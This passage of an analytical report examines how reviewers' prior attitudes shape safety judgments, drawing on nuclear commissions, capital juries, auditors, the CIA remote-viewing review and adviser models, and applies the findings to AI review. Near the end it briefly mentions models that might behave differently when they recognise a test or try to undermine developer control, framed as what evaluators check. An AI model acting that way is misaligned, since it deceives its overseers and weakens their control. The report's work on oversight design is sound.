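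In *Sicherheitsbewertung der belgischen Atomkraftwerke Tihange 2 und Doel 3 durch die Reaktorsicherheits-Kommission* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018), the government gave a more detailed account of Framatome's role. No Framatome employees belonged to the working group that drafted the opinion, and none were present when the full commission adopted it. Two did attend the committee meeting that discussed the draft, where they could have influenced the text.

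Much of the dispute was about the threshold for approval. The RSK had assessed whether the Belgian case for the vessels' integrity was sound. The twelve groups thought that any open question about such an important component should lead to a negative verdict. Wolfgang Renneberg, a former head of the ministry's reactor safety department, said it had been an "iron law" that nobody could install a vessel with flawed steel. Under that rule, no calculation could have cleared the two reactors.

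The ministry thought that old nuclear plants should close, so it probably didn't want the RSK's conclusion. But the opinion's credibility depends more on the members' leanings than on the ministry's. In the worked example, a skeptic's approval reduces the probability of danger from 10% to about 1%, a neutral reviewer's to 3% and an enthusiast's only to 7%. If the twelve groups were right that the commission leaned toward the industry, its opinion was only mildly reassuring.

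The public also heard a stronger verdict than the commission had given. According to the letter, a ministry spokesperson said the cracks didn't impair the reactors' safety, while the RSK's chair said the opinion took no position on whether the reactors should keep running. The groups also cited critical work by other experts, and named Gregory Jaczko, the former NRC chairman, among those who had studied the reactors. The government told parliament it had no document stating its position on criticism from one such group of experts.

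### Votes and outcomes

Nobody seems to have published a count of the RSK's votes or dissents. The government said only that the commission had discussed and adopted the opinion at its May 2018 meeting. A unanimous vote could have meant that the evidence persuaded both opponents and supporters, or that only one side was still represented. The groups wrote in their letter that the statute limits members to two three-year terms, so those whom Trittin appointed in 1999 should have left long before 2018. The Belgian opinion therefore can't show how his mixture of opponents and supporters worked.

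It's even harder to tell whether the mixed commission made German reactors safer. The government negotiated the phase-out directly with the electricity companies, so the most important decision about the plants didn't depend on who sat on the RSK. Upgrades, regulatory changes and engineering experience also affected safety in the same years.

Historians could still compare the two commissions that Trittin dissolved. He replaced all but two of the RSK's members, but nine of the new SSK's 14 members had served on the old one. If his appointments changed the advice, the RSK's opinions should have shifted more than the SSK's after 1999. This would be only a rough test because the two commissions reviewed different subjects, but many of their opinions are public. Records of how individual members voted would make the test much more useful.

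## Capital jurors and financial auditors: attitude screening tested directly

Records of expert panels seldom show what members believed before they heard the evidence. Researchers who study death penalty jurors and financial auditors have measured each person's attitude separately and compared it with that person's judgment of a case that everyone saw. US courts dismiss prospective jurors who hold a particular view, while auditing standards require every auditor to be skeptical, whatever their temperament.

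### How courts screen jurors

In most US states with the death penalty, the same jury decides whether the defendant is guilty and, if it convicts on a capital charge, chooses the sentence. Before the trial, the judge and lawyers question prospective jurors about capital punishment. The judge dismisses anyone whose opposition to it would keep them from doing their duty as a juror. Lawyers call this *death qualification*. People dismissed because of how they might handle the sentence therefore have no say on guilt either.

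Until 1968, courts commonly dismissed everyone who had scruples about executions from capital juries. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this produced juries biased toward death sentences. Courts could still dismiss people who made it "unmistakably clear" that they would automatically vote against a death sentence, or that they couldn't judge guilt impartially. *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985) gave judges more latitude. They can now dismiss people whose views would "prevent or substantially impair" their performance as jurors, as *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986) restates the test.

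In his *McCree* dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall cited surveys suggesting that death qualification excludes 11 to 17% of the people who could judge guilt fairly. At those rates, a jury of 12 drawn at random would have a 75 to 89% chance of including at least one of them.

### A filmed murder trial

*The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict* (Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth, 1984) tested whether excluding these people changes verdicts. The researchers recruited 288 adults who were eligible for jury service in California, mostly through newspaper advertisements, and asked them by telephone about the death penalty. Thirty said they could never vote for it, and 258 said they would consider it. The researchers left out anyone who said they couldn't be fair about guilt in a capital case, so the 30 opponents would all have been acceptable jurors in an ordinary trial.

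All the participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour reenactment of a real homicide trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar after a quarrel. Two witnesses said he stabbed downward, while he said the victim came at him with a razor and ran onto his knife. Each participant privately chose one of four verdicts. Most of them then discussed the case for an hour in juries of 12 and voted again.

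| | Would consider a death sentence | Would never impose one |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Second-degree murder | 21.3% | 23.3% |
| Manslaughter | 48.9% | 26.7% |
| Not guilty | 22.1% | 46.7% |
| Not guilty, after discussion | 13.7% | 34.5% |

On the first vote, 78% of people who would consider a death sentence found the defendant guilty of something, compared with 53% of opponents. The 95% confidence interval for this gap is wide, from about 6 to 43 percentage points, because there were only 30 opponents. The gap was still about 21 points after an hour of argument.

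The two groups chose murder about equally often, at 29% and 27%. They disagreed over whether the stabbing was manslaughter or no crime. This trial therefore offers little evidence that death qualification produces more murder convictions, although a case with stronger signs of planning might have divided the groups over different verdicts.

Attitude to the death penalty predicted how harshly people voted better than anything else the researchers measured, including age, sex and education, which predicted almost nothing. Its correlation with votes was still only 0.19, which leaves more than 95% of the variation unexplained.

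### Mixed juries and screened juries

Cowan and colleagues put two to four opponents on each of ten mixed juries and none on the screened juries. They analyzed nine screened juries after discarding a tenth, in which an amateur actor who had recently starred in *Twelve Angry Men* dominated the discussion with arguments from the play.

Members of mixed juries correctly answered 9.2 of 14 questions about the evidence, compared with 8.5 for members of screened juries. The opponents didn't remember significantly more than other jurors, and the advantage remained when the researchers compared only the death-qualified members of each kind of jury. Serving alongside opponents therefore seems to have helped jurors who would have passed the screening. It didn't help them remember the judge's instructions, since members of both kinds of jury got about 12 of 18 true-or-false questions right, where guessing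 would have given 9.

Members of mixed juries also found two prosecution witnesses, a police officer and a pathologist, less believable. They rated the defense witnesses lower too, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for jurors' first votes.

Members of mixed juries were less satisfied with their jury's work, found the case harder and were less sure that the discussion had been fair. An agency that judged its panels by member satisfaction might therefore prefer those that examined the evidence less critically.

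The memory result needs caution because jurors who deliberate together influence one another, but the statistical tests seem to have treated them as independent. With only 19 juries, a difference of less than one question could easily be chance. Cowan and colleagues called this part of their work exploratory and wanted someone to replicate it.

### Why attitudes changed verdicts

Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984), in *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness*, invited some of the same people back to find out why their verdicts differed. Nineteen death-qualified people and 16 opponents of the death penalty watched a white police officer and a Black defendant give conflicting accounts of a scuffle. The death-qualified group answered more favorably to the prosecution on all 16 questions, and the difference was statistically significant on ten. On a combined scale from 16 to 96, the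 death-qualified group averaged 69.6 and the opponents averaged 52.0.

The researchers also asked how much people would regret different mistaken verdicts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Death-qualified people expected to regret harsh and lenient mistakes about equally, while opponents expected to regret harsh ones more. Under the comparison described at the start, someone who thinks it is ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one should need to be 91% sure before convicting. The average answers about first-degree murder give thresholds for convicting of 48% for the death-qualified group and 56% for the opponents. But when Cowan and colleagues had asked people directly how sure they would need to be, both groups said about 86%. Thompson and colleagues warned that regret is only a rough guide to a juror's threshold.

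The evidence that attitude changes how people read testimony is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their threshold. Telling reviewers how bad each kind of error is would not correct differences in how they read evidence. Neither experiment shows which group read the testimony better. The researchers scripted the scuffle to be ambiguous, so it had no right answer.

### The Supreme Court's objections

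Ardia McCree was serving life in prison for killing a shop owner in Arkansas. The judge at his trial had dismissed eight opponents of the death penalty, and McCree argued that this had slanted the jury toward convicting him. He submitted 15 studies, and the Supreme Court found fault with all of them:

- Only six measured the effect on verdicts, and the Court had already called three of those too tentative in 1968.
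- The participants in the other three weren't real jurors deciding a real defendant's fate.
- None of the three newer studies could predict how often a jury's final verdict would change.
- Only Cowan and colleagues had left out people who couldn't be fair about guilt. In their data, 37% of the people who would never impose a death sentence fell into this group.

One of the researchers, Thompson (1989), answered these points in *Death Qualification After Wainwright v. Witt and Lockhart v. McCree*, complaining that the Court had dismissed each study for its own flaw without asking whether any flaw could explain why they all agreed. Three other studies had also left out people who couldn't be fair about guilt, and one of the three studies the Court had called tentative, by Hans Zeisel, did use real jurors. Zeisel asked jurors in Chicago and New York how they had first voted in actual trials,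 which gave him 464 votes. He grouped the votes by how the whole jury had split, as a rough control for the strength of the evidence. In 10 of the 11 groups, jurors without scruples about the death penalty had voted guilty more often than jurors with them.

Thompson's reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the Court's point about final verdicts is harder to answer. On Cowan and colleagues' figures, replacing two death penalty opponents on a jury of 12 with death-qualified jurors adds only about half a guilty vote to the first ballot. But when a verdict must be unanimous, one determined juror can block it, so a small average change could still matter in close cases.

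The Court then assumed that the studies were right and upheld death qualification anyway. It held that a jury is impartial if its members "will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts", whatever mix of opinions they hold. It said that requiring balance would force judges to make sure that each jury had the right number of Democrats and Republicans, young people and old people. Thompson replied that McCree had asked the state to stop removing people from one side, not to balance the jury. An agency choosing reviewers can likewise avoid screening out a viewpoint without deciding how many seats each viewpoint deserves.

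### Hidden effects of screening

Excluding both extremes can still tilt a panel. California also dismissed prospective jurors who would automatically vote for death, and in 1980 its supreme court thought this might cancel out the bias toward conviction created by excluding death penalty opponents. Thompson reports that later surveys found only about 1% of the population would automatically vote for death, far too few to offset the exclusion of opponents. If an agency excluded AI reviewers with extreme views in either direction, the effect would also depend on which extreme was more common among the candidates.

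Asking about attitudes may also change them. Marshall's dissent describes an experiment by Craig Haney in which people who had been through death-qualification questioning became more likely to believe the defendant was guilty. An agency could reduce this risk by collecting reviewers' views privately, well before they see a case.

People do not always act on the attitudes they state. Robinson (1993), in *What Does "Unwilling" to Impose the Death Penalty Mean Anyway?*, raised this question about the people whom courts exclude. Cowan and colleagues cite earlier data from George Jurow, who asked people to choose penalties in 14 real and fictitious cases, including that of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. On average, those who said they could never vote for death did so in 0.33 cases, and those who said they would always vote for death declined to in 2.4. Stated attitudes predicted behavior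 well, but not perfectly.

### Later studies and the Kansas case

Death penalty attitudes probably have a real but modest effect on verdicts. When Mike Allen, Edward Mabry and Drue-Marie McKelton combined the available research in 1998, they found an average correlation of 0.17 between favoring the death penalty and voting to convict, close to Cowan and colleagues' figure. But Elliott and Robinson found no effect in *Death penalty attitudes and the tendency to convict or acquit* (1991).

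*McCree* remains the law. In April 2025, a Kansas judge dismissed a new challenge to death qualification, according to The Lawrence Times' *Kansas judge tosses death penalty challenge but says capital punishment is flawed* (2025). The judge criticized the cost of a death penalty that Kansas had not used since restoring it in 1994, but didn't rule on the broad constitutional claims. The ACLU of Kansas explains that neither defendant still faced execution. One had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had stopped seeking death for the other when he gave up his right to a jury.

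The evidence in Kansas was mainly about race. The ACLU's *Hearings Conclude in Historic Challenge to the Death Penalty and Death Qualification* reports that Mona Lynch studied two of the state's counties and found that Black prospective jurors were more likely to oppose the death penalty and to be excluded for it. The ACLU brought the challenge, but the Death Penalty Information Center's *Black History Forty Years After Supreme Court Upheld Death Qualification of Juries* also describes a consistent pattern of disproportionate racial exclusion. Screening out people with one attitude also removes other characteristics that go with it. Field's survey suggests that, among AI experts, these would include knowledge of particular research.

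### Neutral auditors and doubting auditors

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain serious errors or fraud. Much of the evidence comes from the managers whose work the auditor is checking, just as AI reviewers often depend on the developer's test results. Auditing standards require "professional skepticism", but accountants disagree about what an auditor should assume at the start. An auditor with a *neutral stance* assumes neither honesty nor dishonesty, while an auditor with *presumptive doubt* assumes some dishonesty until the evidence shows otherwise.

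US auditing standards long described the neutral stance. In 2000, the Panel on Audit Effectiveness, set up by the American profession's oversight board, recommended that auditors presume the possibility of dishonest management during one phase of their work. In the worked example, this presumptive doubt means starting with a higher probability of danger.

Kathy Hurtt's 2010 scale is the best-known measure of the neutral kind of skepticism. People rate 30 statements about themselves from 1 to 6, and the statements cover six traits: a questioning mind, willingness to suspend judgment, desire for knowledge, interest in other people's motives, self-esteem and independence. A high scorer needn't expect managers to lie, so the scale measures habits that might improve discernment more than it measures prior attitude.

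Luc Quadackers, Tom Groot and Arnold Wright (2014) compared Hurtt's scale with a measure of presumptive doubt, an older questionnaire about trust in other people that they scored in reverse. They gave both to 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at the Dutch branch of one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors then judged cases in which the client's control environment (its management's general approach to preventing errors and fraud) posed a higher or a lower risk. Presumptive doubt predicted skeptical judgments better than Hurtt's scale did, especially when the risk was higher.

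Quadackers, Groot and Wright saw this as support for presumptive doubt, because auditing standards call for more skepticism when risk is higher. But it isn't surprising that distrustful people make distrustful judgments. To show that they make better auditors, a study would need cases in which the researchers knew which accounts were fraudulent.

### The cost of too much doubt

An auditor who is too suspicious wastes effort on honest clients. Suppose that 2% of accounts contain a serious fraud, and an auditor finds a warning sign that is five times as likely in fraudulent accounts as in honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fraud rises to 9%. An auditor who started by presuming a 20% chance would now put it at 56%, and might begin an expensive investigation. About ten out of eleven such investigations would find nothing. They could still be worthwhile if a missed fraud did enough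 damage, but an auditor can take that damage into account without overestimating the probability of fraud.

In experiments by Joseph Brazel and colleagues (2016), supervisors gave lower ratings to auditors whose appropriate but costly skepticism turned up no misstatement. An auditor who expects this has a reason to stop asking questions. An agency that wants skeptical reviewers would need to judge them by whether their concerns were reasonable when raised.

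ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, requires some checks regardless of the auditor's opinion of the client. The revised version, issued in 2025, applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. Auditors must remain skeptical throughout and recognize that fraud is possible, though they don't have to believe that a particular manager is dishonest. At every client, they must treat the possibility that managers will override the company's controls as a significant risk. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue unless they can justify an exception. An AI regulator could similarly require reviewers to check whether a model had behaved differently because it recognized a test, whatever they thought of the developer.

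### Choosing people or asking for a stance

Asking everyone to doubt has practical advantages over screening. The agency keeps people it would otherwise exclude and doesn't have to investigate their opinions. It can also ask for more doubt where the risk is higher, which it can't do with a fixed panel.

But giving everyone the same instruction doesn't remove differences in attitude. The mock jurors all heard the same explanation of reasonable doubt, and the Dutch auditors all had the same professional duty of skepticism, yet attitude still predicted judgments in both groups. An instructed stance may also be weaker than a sincere one, much as an assigned critic may be less persuasive than a real dissenter. The jury experiments and the Dutch study didn't directly compare instructed and sincere distrust, because none of them told trusting people to act distrustfully.

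Tina Carpenter and Jane Reimers (2013) found that auditors identified relevant fraud risks better when the partner in charge emphasized skepticism. A regulator could therefore start with clear instructions and required checks, and consider reviewers' attitudes only if some were still consistently stricter than others.

### From mock trials to technical review

Auditors resemble AI safety reviewers more than jurors do. They are trained professionals who see many cases and must document their reasoning, while most jurors have no special training. Views about executions are also largely moral, whereas a view about whether a model is dangerous is partly a prediction that reviewers can correct with evidence. But the auditors in these experiments worked through short written cases. They didn't have weeks to request more records, and no investor lost money if they were wrong.

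We therefore can't infer much about AI review from the size of these effects. Their direction is more likely to carry over, at least where the evidence is ambiguous and the reviewer has to decide whose account to trust. Attitude should matter less when measurements are clear, as Koehler's experiments on scientists also suggest.

The benefit of mixed juries may carry over only partly to AI review. Cowan and colleagues didn't let their jurors take notes, so jurors could correct a mistaken fact only from another member's memory. AI reviewers can look up a test result. They would gain more from a colleague who asked whether the test had measured the right thing. The jury experiment provides only indirect evidence of that benefit, through the lower ratings that mixed juries gave to witnesses.

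## Reviewers appointed to opposite sides

An official can give the same evidence to two reviewers who disagree and ask each for a separate report, instead of putting people with different views on a panel to vote. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid for such a review in 1995, when it had to decide whether psychics were useful as spies.

### Two reports on psychic spying

US intelligence agencies had spent about 20 years and $20 million studying "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe places one has never visited, according to UC Davis' *'Psychic Spying' Research Produces Credible Evidence*. Congress wanted the CIA to take over the program, called Star Gate, from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA first approached the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, about reviewing the program. The CIA's *Star Gate Transfer Chronology* records that the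 Council lined up four reviewers and then refused, saying that the case for remote viewing was "virtually nonexistent".

The CIA then hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit that described itself as neutral on the subject. But AIR's president, David Goslin, had been directly involved in a skeptical 1988 study by the Council, according to the CIA's *Star Gate Review Contract* (1995).

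*An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) explains that AIR chose two experts to represent the two sides. Jessica Utts, a statistician, had published articles favorable to psychic claims, while Ray Hyman, a psychologist, was a well-known skeptic. Utts also had direct experience with the program, and Hyman had served on the committee behind the 1988 study. Two AIR methodologists with no background in the field, Michael Mumford and Andrew Rose, would consider whatever Utts and Hyman couldn't resolve.

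Utts and Hyman had the same set of about 80 publications. In a typical recent experiment, a viewer tried to describe a hidden photograph from *National Geographic*. A judge who didn't know which photograph was hidden then ranked five candidates by how well they fitted the description. If the viewer had no psychic ability and the procedure had no flaw, the hidden photograph should come first a fifth of the time.

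*An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (American Institutes for Research, 1995), a draft of the final report, lists the four questions both reviewers answered: whether there was a statistically significant effect, whether it was paranormal, what might explain it, and what it implied for practical use. After exchanging reports, the reviewers joined conference calls to work out where they disagreed and why.

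The two reviewers agreed on a surprising amount. In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena* (Hyman, 1995), the skeptic accepted that the results were too large and consistent to be flukes, and that the ten newest experiments avoided the obvious flaws of earlier ones. Both reviewers worried that a single judge, apparently the principal investigator, had scored the matches, and they wanted independent judges to rescore the same descriptions.

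They disagreed about what the results meant. Utts thought that similar effects at several laboratories ruled out flaws and established psychic ability by the ordinary standards of science. Hyman replied that averages from different kinds of experiment can look alike for unrelated reasons. He also pointed out that each earlier generation of researchers had presented seemingly flawless evidence, which their successors abandoned. Utts answered that small effects need large samples, and cited the trial of over 22,000 people that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks.

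Like Koehler's parapsychologists and skeptics, Utts and Hyman could both have reasoned correctly from different starting beliefs. Once chance is ruled out, the main remaining explanations are psychic ability and a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose either would produce the observed results equally well, and two readers both put the prior probability of a hidden flaw at 10%. A reader who started with a 20% probability of psychic ability should now put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. One who started at 0.1% should put it at about 1%. More results from the same laboratory won't bring the two readers closer to agreement if a flaw could explain those too. Nobody recorded what Utts and Hyman believed beforehand, so these figures only illustrate how such a dispute can persist.

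### How the CIA decided

Mumford and colleagues mostly sided with Hyman on the science. They accepted that the experiments had found something unexplained, but concluded that nobody could tell whether it came from the viewers, the judge or the method, because the program kept using the same ones. But they agreed with Utts that an effect can be worth studying even if it appears only occasionally.

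The decision depended more on a separate investigation of how the agencies had used the psychics. AIR interviewed seven representatives of the agencies that had requested information, along with three viewers and the program's manager. None of the agencies had ever acted on a viewer's report. Users rated the value of 40 recent reports at 3.5 on average, on a scale from 1 (major significance) to 5 (none). Viewers also said they had altered reports to fit what they already knew about a case. The interviews covered only people involved when the program was suspended in 1995, so they provide little evidence about its earlier years.

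In *Star Gate* (1995), a CIA memo dated five days after AIR's draft, an official recommended ending both the spying and the research. The information was too vague to use whether or not psychic ability was real, so the CIA didn't have to decide who was right about it.

The two reviewers had produced a short list of disputed points and an inexpensive test of one of them. If independent judges couldn't match the old descriptions to the right photographs, the case for remote viewing would be much weaker. Hyman had good reason to want this test. He described earlier experiments by David Marks and Richard Kammann in which a judge was astonished by how well the descriptions fitted the sites he had matched them to, even though the matches were wrong. The Gorleben hearing in Germany had similarly narrowed a dispute between critics and supporters of nuclear power, but in both cases someone else still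 had to decide.

### Advice against the adviser's own leaning

Economists and political scientists have identified several reasons why an official might prefer biased advisers to neutral ones. The simplest comes from Calvert's 1985 model of a decision maker who relies on imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) summarizes the model as showing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn of a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

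How the reviewers in the worked example affect a decision depends on what the official believes. Suppose an official believes only 2% of AI systems are dangerous and considers a false approval nine times as bad as a false rejection. The official should reject a system only if the probability of danger exceeds 10%. A neutral reviewer's objection raises that probability from 2% to about 6.5%, so the official still approves the system. The neutral reviewer's advice is useless here because it can never change the decision. An enthusiast's objection raises the probability to 19%, which is enough for a rejection.

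The same reasoning applies to an official who thinks that 40% of systems are dangerous and would normally reject them. A neutral reviewer's approval lowers the probability of danger only to 16%, while a skeptical reviewer's approval lowers it to 5%. Each official therefore does best to consult a reviewer who shares their leaning.

This result holds only if the official knows which way the adviser leans and hears only a yes or a no. If the neutral reviewer reported the full evidence, the official could apply their own threshold and would not need a biased adviser. The official's starting belief also has to be right, because the enthusiast did worse than the neutral reviewer when 10% of systems were dangerous. Calvert's model explains why seeking like-minded advisers can be rational, but it gives the public little reason to welcome the practice.

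### Two advocates instead of one investigator

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) is about how much effort investigators make. An official usually can't see how hard a reviewer has looked, and may have to base any reward on the decision that follows. A simplified version of the paper's model shows why this is a problem for a neutral investigator.

Suppose one reviewer can search for evidence that a system is dangerous and separately for evidence that it is safe. Each search succeeds half the time. If the reviewer finds evidence on only one side, an official decides accordingly. If the reviewer finds both kinds or neither, the official orders more tests. The official pays the reviewer a bonus when the evidence leads to a clear decision.

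A reviewer who does one search has a 50% chance of the bonus. A second search leaves the chance at 50%, because the new evidence is as likely to cancel the first finding as to supply a missing one, so the reviewer has no reason to do it. Paying the bonus when the official orders more tests would be worse, since a reviewer could earn it by doing nothing.

Now suppose the official hires two advocates and pays one a bonus for a rejection and the other a bonus for an approval. An advocate can't win without searching, and each wins 25% of the time if both search, so both will search as long as the bonus is more than four times the cost of searching.

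The advocates don't need to believe in their side, since the bonus gives them a reason to work. But the model assumes that the official can recognize good evidence and weigh the two cases fairly, and that the official can't pay for evidence directly. *Partisan Advocates* relaxes the last assumption by letting pay depend on the information provided, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

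Paid advocates have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. Kamenica describes an earlier result by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, which suggests that the truth still comes out if people can withhold evidence but not fake it, and someone always wants the truth known. In AI review, however, the developer may be the only party with a damaging test result. An opposing advocate without access to the system can't reveal what the developer leaves out.

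### Advisers who want to persuade

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies advisers who want the same outcome as the official but start with a different belief about the facts. That difference in belief is close to what prior attitude means in safety review. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, then decides whether to disclose it.

To see the incentive, suppose the right level of restriction equals a system's true danger, measured on the same scale. The official's best guess of the danger is 0 and a more worried adviser's is 1, each with a variance of 1. If the adviser manages to complete a test, its result *s* is the true danger plus noise with a variance of 1. The loss is the square of the error in the restriction. The official sets the restriction at *s*/2 if there is a test result and at 0 if there isn't.

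If the adviser's guess differs from the official's by *m*, the adviser expects the loss to be 1 + *m*² without a test and 0.5 + 0.25*m*² with one that is always disclosed. The expected benefit of the test is therefore

0.5 + 0.75*m*².

This is 0.5 for an adviser who agrees with the official and 1.25 for the worried adviser, who will therefore work harder to get a result. People who think the official is wrong expect the evidence to prove it.

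The drawback is that the worried adviser may hide some findings. Suppose the test result is −1, which is mildly reassuring. The adviser's own estimate falls from 1 to 0, but the official would relax the restriction to −0.5 on seeing the result, so the adviser prefers to say nothing and leave the restriction at 0. A result of −3 would lower the adviser's estimate to −1, and disclosing it would bring the official closer to that figure than silence would. The adviser therefore discloses strong contrary evidence but may withhold weaker contrary evidence. An enthusiast would instead hide mildly worrying results, which is more dangerous in a safety review.

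An official who expects an adviser to hide some evidence will be suspicious when the adviser reports nothing. Che and Kartik point out that this suspicion gives the adviser another reason to look for evidence worth disclosing. They conclude that an official with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees with the official at least slightly, because the extra effort that a small disagreement produces more than makes up for the little that the adviser hides.

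Their model also gives a reason to treat opinions differently from conflicts of interest. Someone who merely wants a different outcome, such as a shareholder, has no reason to expect the evidence to move the official toward that outcome. That person still has a motive to hide findings but less motive to search for them.

The official also has to keep control of the decision. An adviser who can impose their view doesn't need to persuade anyone, so they have less reason to look for evidence. Che and Kartik's argument therefore supports hiring a skeptic to advise a regulator, but not letting the skeptic make the decision.

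Adding a second adviser doesn't always help. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader can consult a loyal but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Sometimes the leader should drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful.

All of these arguments except Calvert's depend on a judge who can understand technical evidence and is willing to be persuaded by it. Appointing opposite sides therefore moves the question of attitude from the reviewers to the judge. In the remote-viewing review, AIR's methodologists could follow the statistics, but they still had to choose how much evidence a paranormal claim needed. A judge with Utts's standard of proof could have read the same two reports and ruled for her.

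### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

An organization without a real skeptic can ask someone to argue as one. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticized a plan than when they relied on an expert's recommendation alone. He found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan based on opposite assumptions.

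A sincere dissenter may help a group more than an appointed one. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups that contained a real dissenter with groups that contained a devil's advocate, someone told to argue the other side. The real dissenters prompted more and better solutions. This was true even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately believed the assigned position, so private opinion doesn't fully explain the difference. In a related experiment that year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

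Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) gave 201 employees and managers a business decision to make in small groups and looked at which evidence the groups asked to see. Groups whose members all began with the same preference mostly chose articles that supported it. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

These findings fit Che and Kartik's model more easily than Dewatripont and Tirole's, since an assigned critic has less reason to care about persuading anyone. But the critics in these experiments were not paid a bonus for winning and did not have weeks to investigate. A professional whose job is to break AI systems may search hard for flaws without expecting the systems to be dangerous. The experiments give an agency some reason to prefer a sincere skeptic to an equally competent assigned critic, but much less reason to prefer the skeptic to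 a more skilled tester.

### Agreeing on a test beforehand

Utts and Hyman reviewed experiments that others had already designed, so each could explain the results afterwards in their own way. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents design a study together and agree in advance what each side's view predicts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to exchanging critical articles.

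In an early example from parapsychology, Richard Wiseman, a skeptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psychic effects, tested whether people react physically to a hidden person staring at them over a video link. In their first joint study, published in 1997, they used the same laboratory and procedure, but each ran their own sessions. Schlitz found a statistically significant effect and Wiseman did not. The same thing happened in a second study, but in a third, published in 2006, neither found an effect. The early difference could have been due to chance or to how each of them treated participants. Working together still gave both sides a specific difference to investigate, instead of two sets of incompatible papers.

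A much larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium (2025), tested two theories of consciousness by recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchronization between areas at the back of the brain while an image was visible, but the researchers didn't find it. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity toward the front of the brain when an image disappeared, which was mostly missing too. The results supported some of each theory's other predictions. Neither camp gave up its theory, but both had published predictions that failed, and outsiders could use those failures to judge the theories.

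Opponents sometimes reach agreement. Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. In 2023, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found that happiness leveled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Unlike most safety disputes, this one could be studied with a large body of existing data.

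Forecasters have since tried the method on disagreements about AI risk. Its most useful part for a safety review may be the advance agreement on which test results would count as dangerous. If an enthusiast and a skeptic have both written this down, neither can easily move the threshold after seeing the results. They would still need to agree on a test, and the system's developer might have to give them much more time and access than an ordinary review requires.

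### The case for safety and the case against it

Many industries require a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The organization that built or operates the system usually writes the safety case, so reviewers start with a document by people whose task was to show that the system is safe.

A British inquiry showed how badly this can go. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified",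 but had presented the work to its customer as finished.

He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In this report's terms, the people who wrote and checked the safety case were enthusiasts, at least about this aircraft. Commercial pressure and poor management also contributed, so the inquiry can't show how much of the failure came from their attitude.

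Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages people to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they have been asked to reach, and to give less attention to evidence against it. An engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe will therefore tend to find that it is. Leveson wanted engineers to try instead to show that the system is unsafe, by looking for ways it could cause harm.

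Defenders of safety cases can reply that an independent challenger corrects this bias. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, for example, have proposed safety cases in which authors and reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. This gives someone the job of arguing the other side, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, and leaves a record for the official who has to judge.

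The Nimrod safety case already had an independent adviser, the defense technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had endorsed BAE's work without reading its reports. QinetiQ had no stake in proving the aircraft unsafe, and nothing in the arrangement penalized it for agreeing. A challenger is more likely to help if the agency rewards well-founded objections and the author has to answer them before the system goes into use. Because a challenger who is paid to object will always find something to object to, someone must also be able to tell serious objections from trivial ones.

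## How reviewers of advanced AI are chosen

The companies that build the most capable AI systems still decide whether to release them. Their executives take advice from safety staff they can dismiss. OpenAI's board also has a safety and security committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, which can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. Under the Anthropic safety policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision. These companies pay many employees partly in shares. An FDA adviser with a similar stake in a drug's maker would normally need a waiver to take part in reviewing that drug.

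Outside evaluators can only advise and publish. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is trying to undermine its developers' control. METR and Apollo both depend on developers for access.

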